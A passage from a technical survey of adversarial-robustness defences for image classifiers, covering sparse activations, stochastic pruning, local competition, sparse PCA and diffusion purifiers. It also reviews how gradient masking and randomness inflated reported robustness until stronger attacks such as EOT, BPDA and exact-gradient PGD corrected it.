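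SecML-Torch's tutorial repeats the test on five pictures, using an adversarially trained k-WTA ResNet-18 with γ = 0.1 and a budget of 8/255. After ordinary PGD with 100 steps, the network still classified all five correctly. When PGD kept the best picture found during the run instead of the last one, the network classified three correctly, and adding the averaging method reduced that to one. Five pictures are too few to measure the network's robust accuracy, but the results show how much chance successes matter on a jagged loss. For two of the pictures, ordinary PGD had reached a wrong label during the run but returned to the correct one by the end.

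The tutorial's averaging method used 300 samples per step, while Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000. If it estimated gradients from finite differences, as the text describes, the error would have been several times the length of the gradient. This may be why the attack failed on one picture.

Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences they had broken and offered to share code or adversarial examples. All but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked. The remaining group, which the paper does not name, never replied. In June 2026 the page for the k-WTA code still described the activation function as a way to improve robustness against gradient-based attacks, and did not mention the re-evaluation.

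## Random pruning, local competition and other sparse designs

k-winners-take-all resisted attack only because its jumps spoiled the gradient. Sparsity can also protect a classifier by limiting how far a perturbation can move its output, and that limit holds however the attacker searches. For a linear score, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' example, the limit under an l∞ budget is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Setting some weights to zero and leaving the rest alone lowers this limit, and anyone who has the weights can compute it.

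The limit holds because the zeros stay in the same place. In a network with sparse activations, the zeros change with each picture, so an attacker can influence which values survive as well as their size. Stochastic activation pruning and random local competition both work this way, and most of their apparent robustness seems to come from randomness that disturbs the gradient. Sparse principal component analysis fixes its zeros during training, so it can provide a real limit. The sparse Fourier defence also has a proven limit, but the proof does not cover the pictures its designers tested.

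### Pruning activations at random

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, added random pruning to networks that were already trained. In a layer with activations h₁ to h_a, stochastic activation pruning (SAP) makes r random draws, and each draw picks activation j with probability

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / (|h₁| + … + |h_a|)

SAP zeroes every activation it never draws and divides each of the others by its probability of being drawn at least once, 1 − (1 − pⱼ)^r.

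Suppose the activations are (6, 3, 1) and SAP draws three times. Their chances of surviving are 94%, 66% and 27% respectively. If the 6 survives, it becomes 6.4, and if the 1 survives, it becomes 3.7. Each activation keeps its original value on average, which is why SAP needs no retraining.

Dhillon and colleagues justify the design with game theory. They treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game, where the best strategy is generally random. This is an argument for randomising something, but it doesn't show that pruning by size is a good choice.

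They tested SAP on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20, making as many draws in each layer as that layer had activations. The attack took small gradient-sign steps, with budgets on the 0–255 scale.

| Budget | Original network | SAP, attacked directly | SAP, with pictures made on the original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
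| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

Attacks that ignored stochastic activation pruning (SAP) did much more damage than attacks aimed directly at it, which is a warning sign of masked gradients. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the difference to attacks on SAP being noisy and needing a lot of computation. Their direct attack was also weak, because it averaged only 10 gradients per step and took just four steps of size 1 at a budget of 4.

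Their other experiments suggest that removing values was not what stopped the attack. Keeping only the largest weights, without any randomness, did not improve robustness. They explained that the attacker could compute the pruned network's gradient and the perturbation still passed through the remaining weights. Adding random noise to weights or activations did not match SAP's robustness either, and they left the reason as an open question. Without an attack, SAP lowered the scores of game-playing networks in all six Atari games they tried, by between 4.5% and 65.8%.

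Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP in the same year with EOT, averaging 10 gradients at each step. They also had to fix exploding gradients caused by division by numbers close to zero. They reported that the attack reduced SAP's accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020), by SAP's first author and Carlini, corrected part of this result. Athalye and colleagues had written their own version of SAP, and a flaw in it made the defence weaker than it should have been. EOT, a standard attack on random defences, did not work on a correct version, but BPDA reduced that version's accuracy to 0.1% at 0.031, so SAP still offered almost no protection. A substitute for SAP's backward pass is easy to find because pruning leaves each activation unchanged on average.

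### Competition in small groups

A local winner-takes-all (LWTA) layer divides its units into small blocks, often pairs. One unit in each block passes on its value and the others output zero. In older versions the largest value always won. Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, chose the winner at random. In a block with values h₁ to h_U, unit u wins with probability

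exp(h_u) / (exp(h₁) + … + exp(h_U))

In a pair with values 2 and 1, the smaller value wins 27% of the time. The idea comes from evidence in neuroscience that neurons with similar functions compete in groups and that the same stimulus can activate different neurons each time. Panousis and colleagues also dropped connections at random, with probabilities learned during training, and averaged five runs for each prediction.

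On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 and 200 steps of PGD, an ordinary ReLU network kept 7.0% accuracy and its LWTA counterpart 81.4%. The best variant kept 82.6%, all without adversarial training. Their tests of the same network on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, help to separate sparsity from randomness:

| Network | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 8.2% |
| LWTA, largest value wins | 30.2% |
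| LWTA, largest value wins, random connections | 89.0% |
| LWTA, random winner | 90.0% |
| LWTA, random winner, random connections | 93.5% |

The second and fourth networks are equally sparse, since each passes on one value per pair. Choosing the winner at random raised accuracy by about 60 percentage points, and random connections without random winners did almost as well. If PGD follows the gradient of a single random draw at each step, it will produce this pattern even if the adversarial examples still exist.

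Panousis and colleagues also tracked the class scores while PGD attacked one picture. The ReLU network's scores changed steadily and by a large amount, whereas the LWTA network's scores changed slightly and inconsistently. They concluded that the attacker was "completely obstructed" from using gradient information and offered this as an explanation of robustness, but it is a good description of gradient masking.

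Another reason to doubt these figures is that one CIFAR-10 network, trained on single-step adversarial examples, had 83.0% accuracy on clean images but 87.0% under the C&W attack. As with Sabre, the attack raised accuracy, unless the two figures came from different samples.

Panousis and colleagues also copied their attack settings from Verma and Swami, who had trained groups of networks to represent each label by an error-correcting code. That defence had a reported accuracy of 57% at a perturbation size of 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues found that the logarithms in its implementation made the gradient numerically unstable. They removed the unstable steps, used a margin loss, targeted each wrong label in turn with five restarts, and reduced accuracy to below 5%. The LWTA networks may not have the same fault, but they were tested with attack settings that had already led to an overestimate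 of another defence's robustness.

The highest robustness claims came later that year from *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis, 2021), which combined random winners with adversarial training. The largest CIFAR-10 network had 92.26% clean accuracy and kept 82.60% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best earlier method in the comparison kept 65.88%, with extra training data. The difference-of-logits attack lowered the network's accuracy to 79.00% when it averaged 20 gradients per step.

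They took this small drop as evidence that the gradients were sound. But the correct version of SAP had also withstood EOT, and an attack with a modified backward pass then broke it. For LWTA, a tester could modify the backward pass by replacing the random winner with every unit's value multiplied by its chance of winning. The averaged tests also included no gradient-free attack. The AutoAttack run that left 82.60% accuracy did include Square Attack, but Boytsov and colleagues found that Square Attack is weak against systems whose outputs change between queries.

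The developers measured all these accuracies themselves. RobustBench could not have confirmed them under its launch rules, which excluded random classifiers. Anyone who wants to rely on the 79.00% should first look for an independent attack that targets the choice of winners and, until they find one, treat the figure as an upper bound that may be far too high.

### Making the picture sparse

Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, considered an attacker who may change only a few pixels, at most t, but by any amount. This is a limit on the l0 norm of the change, which counts the changed values. Stickers and graffiti on road signs are roughly this kind of attack.

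Bafna and colleagues' defence uses the discrete cosine transform, which writes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, each with a coefficient. Most small pictures need only a few large coefficients, and JPEG compression depends on this. They kept k = 40 coefficients for each MNIST picture, which has n = 784 pixels, and trained the classifier on the compressed pictures.

Keeping the 40 largest coefficients of an attacked picture would not be enough, because a single extreme pixel affects nearly all of them. The defence therefore tries to separate the picture from the attacker's change. It starts with both estimates at zero, and each round updates them from the results of the round before:

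1. Subtract the estimated change from the received picture, and keep the k largest coefficients of what is left. This is the new estimate of the clean picture.
2. Subtract the estimated clean picture from the received one, and keep the t largest differences. This is the new estimate of the change.

The defence can separate the image from the attacker's change because a sum of a few waves spreads over many pixels, whereas the change affects only a few. Bafna and colleagues prove that the recovered coefficients differ from the original ones by at most a constant times √(kt/n) times the size of the coefficients that compression discards. The proof requires t to be at most a constant times n/k, and the defender must know an upper limit on t in advance.

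The proof needs k · t to be no more than about 0.004 · n, which is roughly 3 for MNIST. With k = 40, the proof doesn't cover even one changed pixel, although n/k is about 20. The method may work well beyond this limit, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments. Even where the proof applies, it limits the distance between two pictures and doesn't guarantee that the classifier gives them the same label. Bafna and colleagues also note that no method could recover the picture in this way from an l∞ attack, which may change every pixel.

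In experiments by Bafna and colleagues, an attack called JSMA changed 30 pixels per MNIST digit and cut accuracy to 41.0%, which the defence raised to 86.1%. When the attack changed 55 pixels, the defended classifier scored 77.7%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, a version of C&W that minimises the number of changed pixels cut accuracy to zero, and the defence raised it to 85.7%. In that test the defence was given the exact number of pixels the attacker had changed in each picture. Both attacks targeted the classifier alone. The researchers described the whole system as non-differentiable and thought it unclear how anyone would attack it. They suggested random starting estimates as a further precaution.

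Tramèr and colleagues doubted the MNIST figures because earlier work had shown that changing 25 pixels is enough to alter the label a person gives. Every step of the defence was differentiable, so they rewrote it to let software compute the gradient through it, then ran the same C&W attack on the defence and classifier together. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network, so the defence had added no measurable robustness.

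Bafna and colleagues also adapted the method to adversarial patches, printed discs that make a classifier label a photograph as a toaster. The defence removes each square block of the photograph in turn and keeps the version whose remainder is sparsest. On 700 ImageNet photographs, the patch lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 12.0%, and the defence raised it to 59.7%. The patch came from earlier work, so this result applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

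A sparse coding front end replaces the fixed waves with a dictionary, a set of patterns learned from data, and rebuilds each picture from the few patterns that fit it best. The attacker can again influence which patterns the system picks, so a test has to include that selection step. Using only a few patterns does not in itself limit what the attacker can do.

### Sparse principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of pictures varies most. A classifier can then work with a picture's position along the first 100 or 200 of these directions instead of its pixels. In ordinary PCA each direction usually involves nearly all the pixels, while sparse PCA restricts each one to a few. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compared the two as preprocessing steps for a classifier.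 On MNIST, each sparse direction used about 5% of the pixels, or roughly 39.

If the classifier after the projection is linear, the whole system is linear, and the limit at the start of this section applies exactly. Let W be the projection matrix and u the classifier's weights. An l∞ attacker cannot change the label as long as

ε < margin / ‖Wᵀu‖₁

where the margin is the distance of the score from the threshold, and ‖Wᵀu‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights that the pixels end up with. If the margin is 2 and the weights add up to 10, no change smaller than 0.2 per pixel can succeed. For l2 changes the formula uses the length of Wᵀu instead.

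Sparsity clearly helps when there is only one direction. The weights of a length-1 direction add up to 28 when spread equally over 784 pixels, but only to about 6.2 when spread equally over 39. For the same margin, the sparse direction therefore withstands an l∞ change about 4.5 times as large.

With 100 directions, the advantage is less certain. Each pixel appears in about five of the directions if they are sparse and in all 100 if they are dense. If the classifier combines the directions with random signs, the typical total weight on a pixel is about the same in both cases. Any advantage has to come from pixels that no sparse direction uses, or from how the trained classifier combines the directions.

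Steunou and colleagues argue that the zeros also lower the limit for l2 changes, but this doesn't follow from their definitions. Ordinary PCA uses directions at right angles, so the projection never lengthens a change. Sparse directions can overlap, in which case the projection may lengthen the change.

Their experiments used a small non-linear network after the projection. For this network they have only a looser bound, which is the network's own sensitivity multiplied by that of W. They did not report how many test pictures either bound certifies. They tested on MNIST and on telling aeroplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures, with budgets from 0.01 to 0.20. They used four attacks: the fast gradient sign method, PGD with 40 steps, a momentum attack with 20 steps, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

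Sparse PCA did better overall than ordinary PCA. Under the single-step attack on MNIST with an l∞ budget of 0.1, it kept more than 95% accuracy, while ordinary PCA fell below 80%. At 0.2, it kept around 70%, and ordinary PCA was close to chance. The difference was small under Square Attack. Under l2 attacks, the two were similar on MNIST for small changes, but sparse PCA had a clearer advantage on aeroplanes and frogs.

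The sparse PCA results are more believable than those for SAP or LWTA because the system doesn't sample, round or pick winners, so PGD has an accurate gradient to follow. But they show only that sparse PCA is better than ordinary PCA. Adversarial training usually keeps more than 90% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, larger than any budget in this study.

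## Cleaning inputs with diffusion and energy-based models

An autoencoder purifier compresses each picture into a short code, which removes detail that the classifier needs. A diffusion model, which has no such code, is a network trained to remove random noise from pictures. Image generators use it to turn pure noise into a picture in many small steps. A purifier instead starts from the incoming picture, adds enough noise to mask the attacker's change, and then uses the model to remove noise, ideally along with whatever the attacker added. Nie and colleagues introduced this design in 2022 as DiffPure, and most later diffusion purifiers are variations on it.

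### Adding noise and removing it

Let x₀ be the incoming picture and ε random noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 for every pixel value. Each forward step t shrinks the picture slightly and adds noise of variance βₜ. Write αₜ = 1 − βₜ, and ᾱₜ for the product of all the α values up to step t. The result of t steps is then

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

so the purifier can reach any step in a single calculation. The developer trains a network ε_θ on clean pictures to estimate ε from xₜ and t, by minimising ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖².

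In a common schedule, βₜ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure stops at step 100, where ᾱₜ is about 0.90. By then it has multiplied the picture by 0.95 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so an attack budget of 8/255 becomes about 0.06. The noise on a typical value is therefore about five times as large as the attacker's change.

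The original reverse process, from the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), goes back one step at a time:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · ( xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t) ) + σₜ · z

Here z is fresh noise and σₜ sets its size. At step 100, one update removes only about 2% of the estimated noise. The whole defence goes as follows:

1. Choose a stopping step t*, draw ε and compute the noisy picture at t*.
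2. Apply the reverse update for t*, t* − 1 and so on down to 1.
3. Give the result to the classifier, which needs no retraining.

### DiffPure's argument for noise

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and altered pictures converge as the forward process adds noise to both. If the distributions are close enough at t*, a reverse process trained on clean pictures should also work on altered ones.

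A calculation for a single picture shows how much depends on "close enough". At step t, the noisy versions of a clean picture and its altered copy follow two normal distributions of equal spread. If δ is the attacker's change, their centres are

√ᾱₜ · ‖δ‖ / √(1 − ᾱₜ)

standard deviations apart. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the largest change within 8/255 has an l2 length of 3.48 on the diffusion model's scale. At step 100 the centres are still about 10 standard deviations apart, and at step 300 about 2.8. The noise hides the change in any one value, but not the total over 3,072 values. The distributions over all pictures overlap more than those for one picture, so this doesn't contradict the theorem. It does show that step 100 leaves plenty of the attacker's change for the network to respond to.

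In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) similarly object that clean and altered pictures often remain noticeably different after the forward process, and that adding enough noise to remove the difference would destroy the picture's structure. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) add that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the picture keeps its class, so the reverse process may return a natural picture of something else.

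### Moving down a learned energy

An energy-based model gives every picture x a number E(x), its energy, which is low for natural pictures and high for others. The probability of a picture is proportional to exp(−E(x)). To purify an input, the system takes a series of Langevin steps, which move it towards lower energy and add a little noise each time:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − h · ∇E(xₖ) + √(2h) · zₖ

where h is the step size and zₖ is fresh noise. The gradient is with respect to the picture, and the network's weights stay fixed.

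Suppose natural inputs have two values, both with mean zero, and variances of 1 and 0.01. For normally distributed data, the gradient part of each step multiplies a deviation by 1 − h/variance. With h = 0.005, a step keeps 99.5% of the first value and 50% of the second. After ten steps, 95% of the first value remains, but only a thousandth of anything the attacker added to the second. The noise also moves the first value randomly by about 0.3 over those steps. More steps would remove more of the attack, but also more of what distinguishes this input from other natural ones. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) also uses normally distributed data to build intuition for diffusion purifiers.

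Yoon and colleagues' purifier ADP learns the score (the gradient of the log probability, equal to −∇E) instead of the energy E. It takes simplified Langevin steps from random starting points and averages the results of several runs. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) object in *PurSAMERE* that this method looks only for points where the score is zero, which may be saddles or artefacts of errors in the network rather than peaks in probability.

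A diffusion model also learns a score, because ε_θ(xₜ, t) divided by −√(1 − ᾱₜ) estimates it at noise level t. Both kinds of purifier therefore push a picture towards more probable ones. The diffusion model uses a different probability density at each noise level, moving from smooth to detailed. It also seems to preserve more of the information the classifier uses. In Lee and Kim's CIFAR-10 comparison (*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, 2023), clean accuracy is 84.1% for an energy-based purifier by Hill and colleagues, 85.7% for ADP and 90.1% for DiffPure.

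### How much noise to add

Lee and Kim varied the design of diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10, as did Li and colleagues. Both groups attacked each version with 200 steps of PGD at 8/255, averaging 20 gradients per step. The resulting robust accuracies are useful for comparing settings, but handling the randomness differently would change them all.

Li and colleagues changed the amount of noise and kept everything else the same:

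| Forward steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.38% | 42.16% |
| 120 | 91.01% | 44.53% |
| 130 | 89.84% | 47.85% |
| 150 | 87.89% | 49.02% |

Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 150 raised robust accuracy by 6.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points. Lee and Kim tried 30 to 300 steps. Clean accuracy fell as the number of steps increased, while robust accuracy rose until about 200 steps and then fell too, because a purifier that destroys the input's content makes the classifier wrong with or without an attack.

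They found two ways to soften this trade-off. One is to purify the same picture several times and combine the predictions. With 200 forward steps, 40 runs raised clean accuracy by 8.17 points and left robust accuracy about the same. The other is to purify the picture in successive rounds, starting with fewer forward steps. Their CIFAR-10 schedule has four rounds of 30 forward steps, two of 50 and two of 125. Combined with ten runs per picture, it raised robust accuracy by about 9 points over DiffPure with the same classifier, at almost the same clean accuracy. However, the attack used to test it could only approximate the gradient, because computing the gradient through the full chain needs too much memory.

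### How many steps back, and whether to add fresh noise

A hundred passes through a large network for every picture is slow. The denoising diffusion implicit model, or DDIM, offers a faster way back. It first estimates the clean picture,

x̂₀ = ( xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t) ) / √ᾱₜ

and then mixes this estimate with the estimated noise in the proportions that belong to the earlier step:

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)

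This update adds no fresh noise, and the system can replace t − 1 with any earlier step, or go straight to x̂₀. The purifier as a whole is still random, because the forward process is. Li and colleagues compared the two samplers after 100 forward steps:

| Sampler and accuracy | 100 reverse steps | 10 steps | 5 steps | 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, clean | 90.49% | 84.77% | 68.75% | 17.58% |
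| DDPM, robust | 45.83% | 41.02% | 31.25% | – |
| DDIM, clean | 93.50% | 92.18% | 92.38% | 91.80% |
| DDIM, robust | 41.21% | 41.02% | 42.16% | 41.41% |

DDPM needs many small steps because, with only a few, it adds large amounts of fresh noise and has too few steps left to remove it. DDIM performs almost as well with one step as with many, so it is the obvious choice where speed matters. DDPM's lead of about 4.6 points at 100 steps may be partly due to the extra randomness the attacker has to deal with.

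Lee and Kim's results differ on one point, because they found DDPM more robust than DDIM with five reverse steps and little forward noise, whereas here DDPM is 11 points less robust. The two groups may have skipped steps in different ways. A designer who wants a short DDPM chain should test it rather than rely on either result.

### Guiding the reverse process

Noise destroys content, so it seems sensible to steer the reverse process back towards the incoming picture. GDMP, a purifier by Wang and colleagues, does this by adding the gradient of a distance between the picture being denoised and the incoming one to each reverse step. Lee and Kim tested it with mean squared error and with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, as the distance.

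| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance helped on clean pictures and seemed harmless under BPDA, but the stronger attack showed that it undid most of the purification. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the incoming picture contains the attacker's change, so pulling the output towards that picture restores the change. With classifier guidance, if the attack has already fooled the classifier, the classifier's gradient pushes the picture further into the wrong class.

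### Retraining the purifier on altered pictures

DiffPure uses a diffusion model that has never met an adversarial example. Li and colleagues' adversarial diffusion bridge model, ADBM, fine-tunes the model so that its reverse process leads from noisy altered pictures to clean ones. Let εₐ be the attacker's change. At the stopping step T, the training input contains εₐ in full, and the share of it falls to zero as t goes to 0. The network has to predict

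ε + ( ᾱ_T · √(1 − ᾱₜ) / ((1 − ᾱ_T) · √ᾱₜ) ) · εₐ

instead of ε alone. It therefore learns to treat the attacker's change as part of the noise.

At each training step, Li and colleagues make a new εₐ with three steps of PGD through the current purifier and a frozen classifier. The earlier denoiser HGD lacked such an attack. To avoid averaging over random draws, they pick one t and one ε and use the same pair for the attack and the weight update that follows. Fine-tuning takes 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the original training.

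With five DDIM steps and a large classifier, ADBM raised robust accuracy from DiffPure's 42.2% to 47.7% against the l∞ changes used in its training. It also gained 5.3 points against l1 changes and 2.5 against l2 changes, which it had not trained on. Clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.9%. When the training attack did not use the classifier, or drew a new timestep t or new noise at each step, average robust accuracy over the three norms fell from 53.5% to about 50%, close to DiffPure's 49.1%. A purifier tuned for one classifier worked about as well with two others.

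Li and colleagues prove that with one reverse step, the expected squared distance between the purified picture and the clean one is at most a constant times the training loss. A loss of zero would mean perfect recovery, but no network can reach it because several clean pictures can lead to the same noisy one, which makes the noise impossible to predict exactly.

### Return to natural pictures, randomness or compression

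Liu and Wei found that diffusion purifiers move altered pictures further from the originals, which contradicts the simplest account of why purifiers help, that they bring the picture back towards the original. On CIFAR-10, the average l2 distance between PGD examples and the clean pictures was 1.08 before purification, 3.64 after DDPM purification and 2.81 after DDIM. SSIM, which is 1 for identical pictures, fell from 0.965 to 0.796 with DDPM. Other attacks, ImageNet pictures and plain random noise gave the same pattern.

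A purified picture could still be natural even if it differed from the original. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of pictures, fell after purification, as DiffPure's theorem would suggest. But when Liu and Wei compared samplers and noise levels, a smaller distance did not reliably go with higher robust accuracy.

They then separated the effect of the input from that of the purifier's own random draws. When they purified one picture repeatedly with different noise, the directions in which the purifier moved it had a correlation of only 0.22. The correlation was 0.93 when they fixed the noise and varied the picture slightly. The random draws caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as the variations in the input did. This makes attacks harder, because an adversarial change computed with one fixed set of random draws is poorly aimed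 at another. Changes computed with two different sets had a correlation of just 0.08.

Some robustness remains even when the attacker knows every random draw, and Liu and Wei attribute it to compression. With the draws fixed, purification reduced the inputs' distance from their common centre from about 1.0 to 0.24. The whole neighbourhood of inputs moves away from the clean picture, which explains the larger distances from that picture, but the neighbourhood also shrinks. If the purifier cuts a change of 8/255 to 23% of its size, the classifier has to withstand a change of less than 2/255.

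To test this, they measured how large a change the classifier alone could withstand around each purified clean image. They then used the compression rate, the average fraction of a small random change that survives purification, to predict robust accuracy without attacking the purifier. The results below are for 100 steps on CIFAR-10. "Reverse only" means running the reverse process without first adding the forward noise.

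| Sampler | Compression rate | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured, draws known to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Reverse only | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions rank the samplers correctly and are fairly close. The two larger errors are both overestimates, as expected, because the rate describes random changes and an attacker can search for directions that the purifier compresses less. The second row counts against DiffPure's argument that the forward noise removes the attack, since robust accuracy was higher without that noise at every number of steps tested. In Liu and Wei's analysis, the reverse process does most of the compressing.

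The compression explanation keeps part of the older one. As in the example with two variances, the purifier strongly shrinks changes that lead away from natural pictures but largely keeps those that lead from one natural picture to another. It therefore does little to remove an attack that moves the input towards another natural picture.

### Three designs from 2026

NADD, from January, uses much more forward noise than DiffPure and tries to preserve the picture's content with a target image. The target is the incoming picture moved a random distance, between a set minimum and maximum, in a random direction. Each reverse step is a weighted mixture of the model's usual update and a move towards the target. The weight on the target falls as the noise does and drops to zero before the end. NADD also adds fresh noise during the reverse steps. With a newer type of diffusion model it takes 29 steps,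 and it purifies an ImageNet picture in 1.08 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 46.98 for Lee and Kim's eight rounds.

The minimum distance should prevent the problem that guidance caused in GDMP. But the target is the incoming picture plus random noise, so it still contains all of the attacker's change. The model's own updates have to remove that change, especially once the pull towards the target has stopped. Nguyen and colleagues also conjecture that the extra noise helps deceive white-box attackers. That would be gradient masking, although they say the defence does not rely on it.

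PurSAMERE, from February, avoids randomness. Like the VAE method of Yang and colleagues, it searches near the incoming picture for a more natural one. Its score for a candidate x is the expected reconstruction error

R(x) = (1/σ²) · E‖x − D(x + σ · noise)‖²

where D is a denoiser. The system adds noise to x, removes it with D, and checks how far the result is from x. Hoang and colleagues show that for small σ, and under assumptions about the learned score, minimising R leads to a local peak in probability. Errors in the network can create false minima, which tend to be narrow. So the search minimises the worst value of R within a small radius of x, which favours broad minima. The noise samples used to estimate R are the same every time, so the attacker can know exactly what the purifier will do and does not need EOT.

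*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) purifies a picture using the relations between its parts. A masked autoencoder cuts a picture into patches, hides some and reconstructs them from the rest, using attention weights to set how much each visible patch contributes to a hidden one. On clean pictures, the model relies mostly on similar patches, but a barely visible attack shifts the weight to distant, unrelated ones and ruins the reconstruction. AMRM-Pure uses this sensitivity to optimise the input so that the relations between patches are restored. Dou and colleagues built one version on a masked autoencoder and another on a masked diffusion model, and fine-tuned further versions of both with a classification loss.

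## Measuring a purifier whose output is random

DiffPure's developers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with an ordinary classifier behind the purifier. This looked like a large advance, because the adversarially trained network of 2017 had only 44.04% under AutoAttack. In most later tests, DiffPure's robust accuracy was between 17% and 48%. The attacks had improved, but the testers also used different rules for deciding when an attack on a random system succeeds. The choice of rule alone can change the result by 30 percentage points.

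An attacker who wants the gradient of the whole system has to backpropagate through about a hundred passes of a large network. Ordinary backpropagation stores the internal values of every pass in memory, so Lee and Kim could fit no more than 20 denoising steps on a graphics card with 40 GB. The purifier also draws fresh noise on each run, so the same altered picture may be classified correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Averaging gradients over several runs (EOT) helps the attacker search, but the tester still has to decide how many runs to score and how to combine the results.

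### Three ways through a long chain

DiffPure's developers computed gradients with the adjoint method, which treats purification as a continuous process and solves a second equation backwards, from the purified picture to the incoming one. This needs little memory because the solver reconstructs the intermediate pictures as it goes instead of storing them. The gradient would be exact with infinitely small steps, but with real steps the reconstructed pictures differ from the ones purification produced, so the gradient is inexact.

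Suppose the process shrinks a value at a rate equal to its size, and each step has length 0.1. Each forward step multiplies the value by 0.9, and each backward step multiplies it by 1.1, so one step in each direction leaves 0.99 of the value. After 100 steps in each direction, the solver arrives at 37% of the original value. With a real purifier, such errors make the solver compute gradients at pictures the purifier never produced.

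Lee and Kim proposed computing gradients through a shorter surrogate of the purifier. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in 10 large steps as in 100 small ones, and backpropagation through 10 steps fits in memory. The attacker uses the surrogate to search for adversarial examples, then tests them on the real purifier. The gradient is correct for the surrogate, so it only approximates the real purifier's gradient.

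Gradient checkpointing computes the gradient of the real purifier. On the way forwards, the program saves the picture after every step and the noise it used, but none of the network's internal values. On the way back, it repeats three operations for each step:

1. Load the saved picture xₜ and rerun the single step that turns it into xₜ₋₁, this time keeping the internal values.
2. Backpropagate through that step, using ∂L/∂xₜ = ∂L/∂xₜ₋₁ · ∂xₜ₋₁/∂xₜ.
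3. Discard the internal values and go on to the step before.

Checkpointing uses the ordinary chain rule, so the gradient is exact as long as each rerun step is identical to the original. The saved pictures take little space, about 12 kilobytes each for CIFAR-10, but the method is slower because the program runs every step forwards twice. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compared checkpointing with ordinary backpropagation on an energy-based purifier that takes 1,500 steps. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory on a 16 GB card beyond 150 steps. Checkpointing handled all 1,500 with constant memory and took about twice as long per step.

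### From 70.64% to about 47%

Lee and Kim ran their usual PGD attack on DiffPure, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. DiffPure's accuracy was 46.84% when the attack used surrogate gradients, 74.38% when it used adjoint gradients, and 81.45% when it used BPDA, which skips the purifier in the backward pass.

Other purifiers lost even more accuracy. The energy-based purifier ADP fell from 66.91% under BPDA to 33.48%, and DISCO, a denoiser that predicts a clean colour for each pixel, fell from 47.18% to zero. A poor gradient can also reverse a conclusion, as happened with SODEF, a defence that lets a network's internal values settle towards a stable point. The classifier without SODEF had 53.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but accuracy was only 49.28% under full backpropagation, so SODEF had made the classifier slightly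 weaker.

Lee and Kim found AutoAttack less effective than PGD against DiffPure, even though they gave AutoAttack the better gradients. DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack. They recommend PGD with averaged gradients for this kind of defence. AutoAttack's weakness may come more from how it handles randomness than from how it chooses its steps. When Du and colleagues ran its adaptive version of PGD and plain PGD with the same averaging and exact gradients, the results were within one percentage point of each other.

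These corrections also changed how purification compares with adversarial training. For a classifier of the same design, an adversarially trained network by Gowal and colleagues kept 66.01% accuracy under PGD and 63.38% under AutoAttack. DiffPure's 46.84% is well below that, as is the 55.82% that Lee and Kim measured for their own eight-round purifier, which had kept 88.40% under BPDA. On ImageNet at 4/255, their purifier did better than the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 they tested, keeping 42.15% against 39.11%, but that attack took only 20 steps and used approximate gradients.

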